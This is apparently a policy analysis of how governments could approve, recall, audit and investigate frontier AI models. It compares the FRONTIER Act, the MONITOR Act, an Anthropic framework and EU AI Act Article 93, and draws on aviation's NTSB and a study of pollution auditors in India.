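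Under one option in Anthropic's framework, the agency could act at once when danger is imminent, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The FRONTIER Act also lets the Secretary act at once, but the Secretary's orders don't need a court's approval. Anthropic's option would still put pressure on the judge, because few judges would want to put a model back online after officials had warned that it might kill people.

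A power to recall a model lets an agency correct a wrongful approval, as the FAA did when it barred American airlines from flying the Boeing 737 MAX until November 2020. But the FAA acted only after the plane's second crash, and it would have been easier to hold the agency to account for waiting if it had published its own estimate of the danger.

The power to recall a model can also make regulators careless about approvals, since they may expect to fix any mistake later. That expectation is reasonable for a model that runs only on its developer's servers. But nobody can recall published weights, so an agency should demand much stronger evidence before it allows their release.

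### Who tests and who investigates

Under an Illinois AI law, developers will hire and pay their own auditors. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects those auditors to compete to inconvenience their customers the least. In the earlier testing example, a good test missed 10 of 50 dangerous models and a poor one missed 35. If every developer chose the evaluator with the poor test, 35 dangerous models would pass, compared with about 22 if officials randomly assigned half the models to each evaluator.

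Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a similar reform on factories in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). The factories normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figure was higher. In the experiment, some factories were randomly assigned auditors paid from a central fund, and other inspectors checked some of the results. Those auditors reported more honestly, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so random assignment may not explain all of the improvement.

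Anthropic's framework suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. This would be hard at first, because few evaluators are capable and an assigned one may know little about the developer's systems. The FRONTIER Act relies more on licences. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified fell short of the safety standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This rule settles in advance who is to blame, but it also gives verifiers a reason to recommend many fixes so that one of them covers whatever goes wrong.

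After a disaster, the agency that approved the product has a reason to find someone else at fault. In American aviation, accidents are therefore investigated by a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, which has been independent of the Transportation Department since 1975. The Board works out the probable cause of an accident and makes recommendations, which the transportation secretary must answer within 90 days. It can't certify planes, ground them or fine anyone. In September 2019 it criticised assumptions about pilots' reactions that Boeing had made and the FAA had accepted for the 737 MAX, and sent the FAA seven recommendations.

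Developers would have to keep logs of what their models did, to give an AI investigator the equivalent of a flight recorder. The investigator would also face a conflict between learning the truth and compensating victims. Manufacturers' engineers help the Board, and the law keeps the Board's conclusions out of damages suits, which probably makes companies more willing to talk. But under the same rule, a hospital suing an AI developer would have to prove the cause of the damage again. A separate investigator is not immune from politics either. President Trump dismissed the Board's vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

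### What each AI proposal leaves open

| Proposal or practice | Useful safeguards | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| US practice since June 2026 | The government's early access lasts 30 days at most | The review framework is secret, and the Fable order came without a hearing or published reasons |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Written findings, conditions, and orders that expire | Nobody has to approve a release, court review comes late, and developers hire their own verifiers |
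| MONITOR Act | An official has to say yes | Published accounts give no deadline and no rule about reasons |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Federal standards, and government evaluators inside companies | Most measures start after 18 months, and one department both tests models and decides on them |
| Anthropic's October draft | A judge decides | The threshold is very high, and companies may pay their evaluators |
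| American AI Security Act | A clear deadline | If the NSA is late, the model goes out without anyone's decision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A quick shutdown after an incident | It does nothing before release and seems not to cover internal tests |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Recall, and review by the EU's courts | The Commission acts only after release, and can't recall published weights |

Suppose again that a customer uses the code-writing model to wreck a hospital's records, causing $40 million in damage. The damage is far below the FRONTIER Act's threshold, so the Secretary would not have to explain anything. The developer's verifier was also looking for catastrophes. Under the MONITOR Act, an official would have approved the model and could have to defend that decision. Under the American AI Security Act, the hospital might discover that the NSA had missed its deadline and that nobody in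 the government had made a decision about the model.

The FRONTIER Act also leaves a gap when an audit finds problems that fall short of an emergency. Bullock found this in the June draft that became the bill. The government could punish a developer for failing to hire an auditor or refusing it access, but a developer that hired one and gave it access might not have to follow its advice. Trahan's office said it might fix this. The July text would also let the Commerce Department raise the computing power and spending thresholds for coverage but not lower them, so if dangerous models became cheaper to train, more of their developers would fall outside the law.

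None of the American proposals appears to create a separate accident investigator. Anthropic's framework would require developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, but to the same agency that could have acted against the model. If that agency had overlooked a warning in the developer's test results, its own staff would be the first to learn of the mistake.
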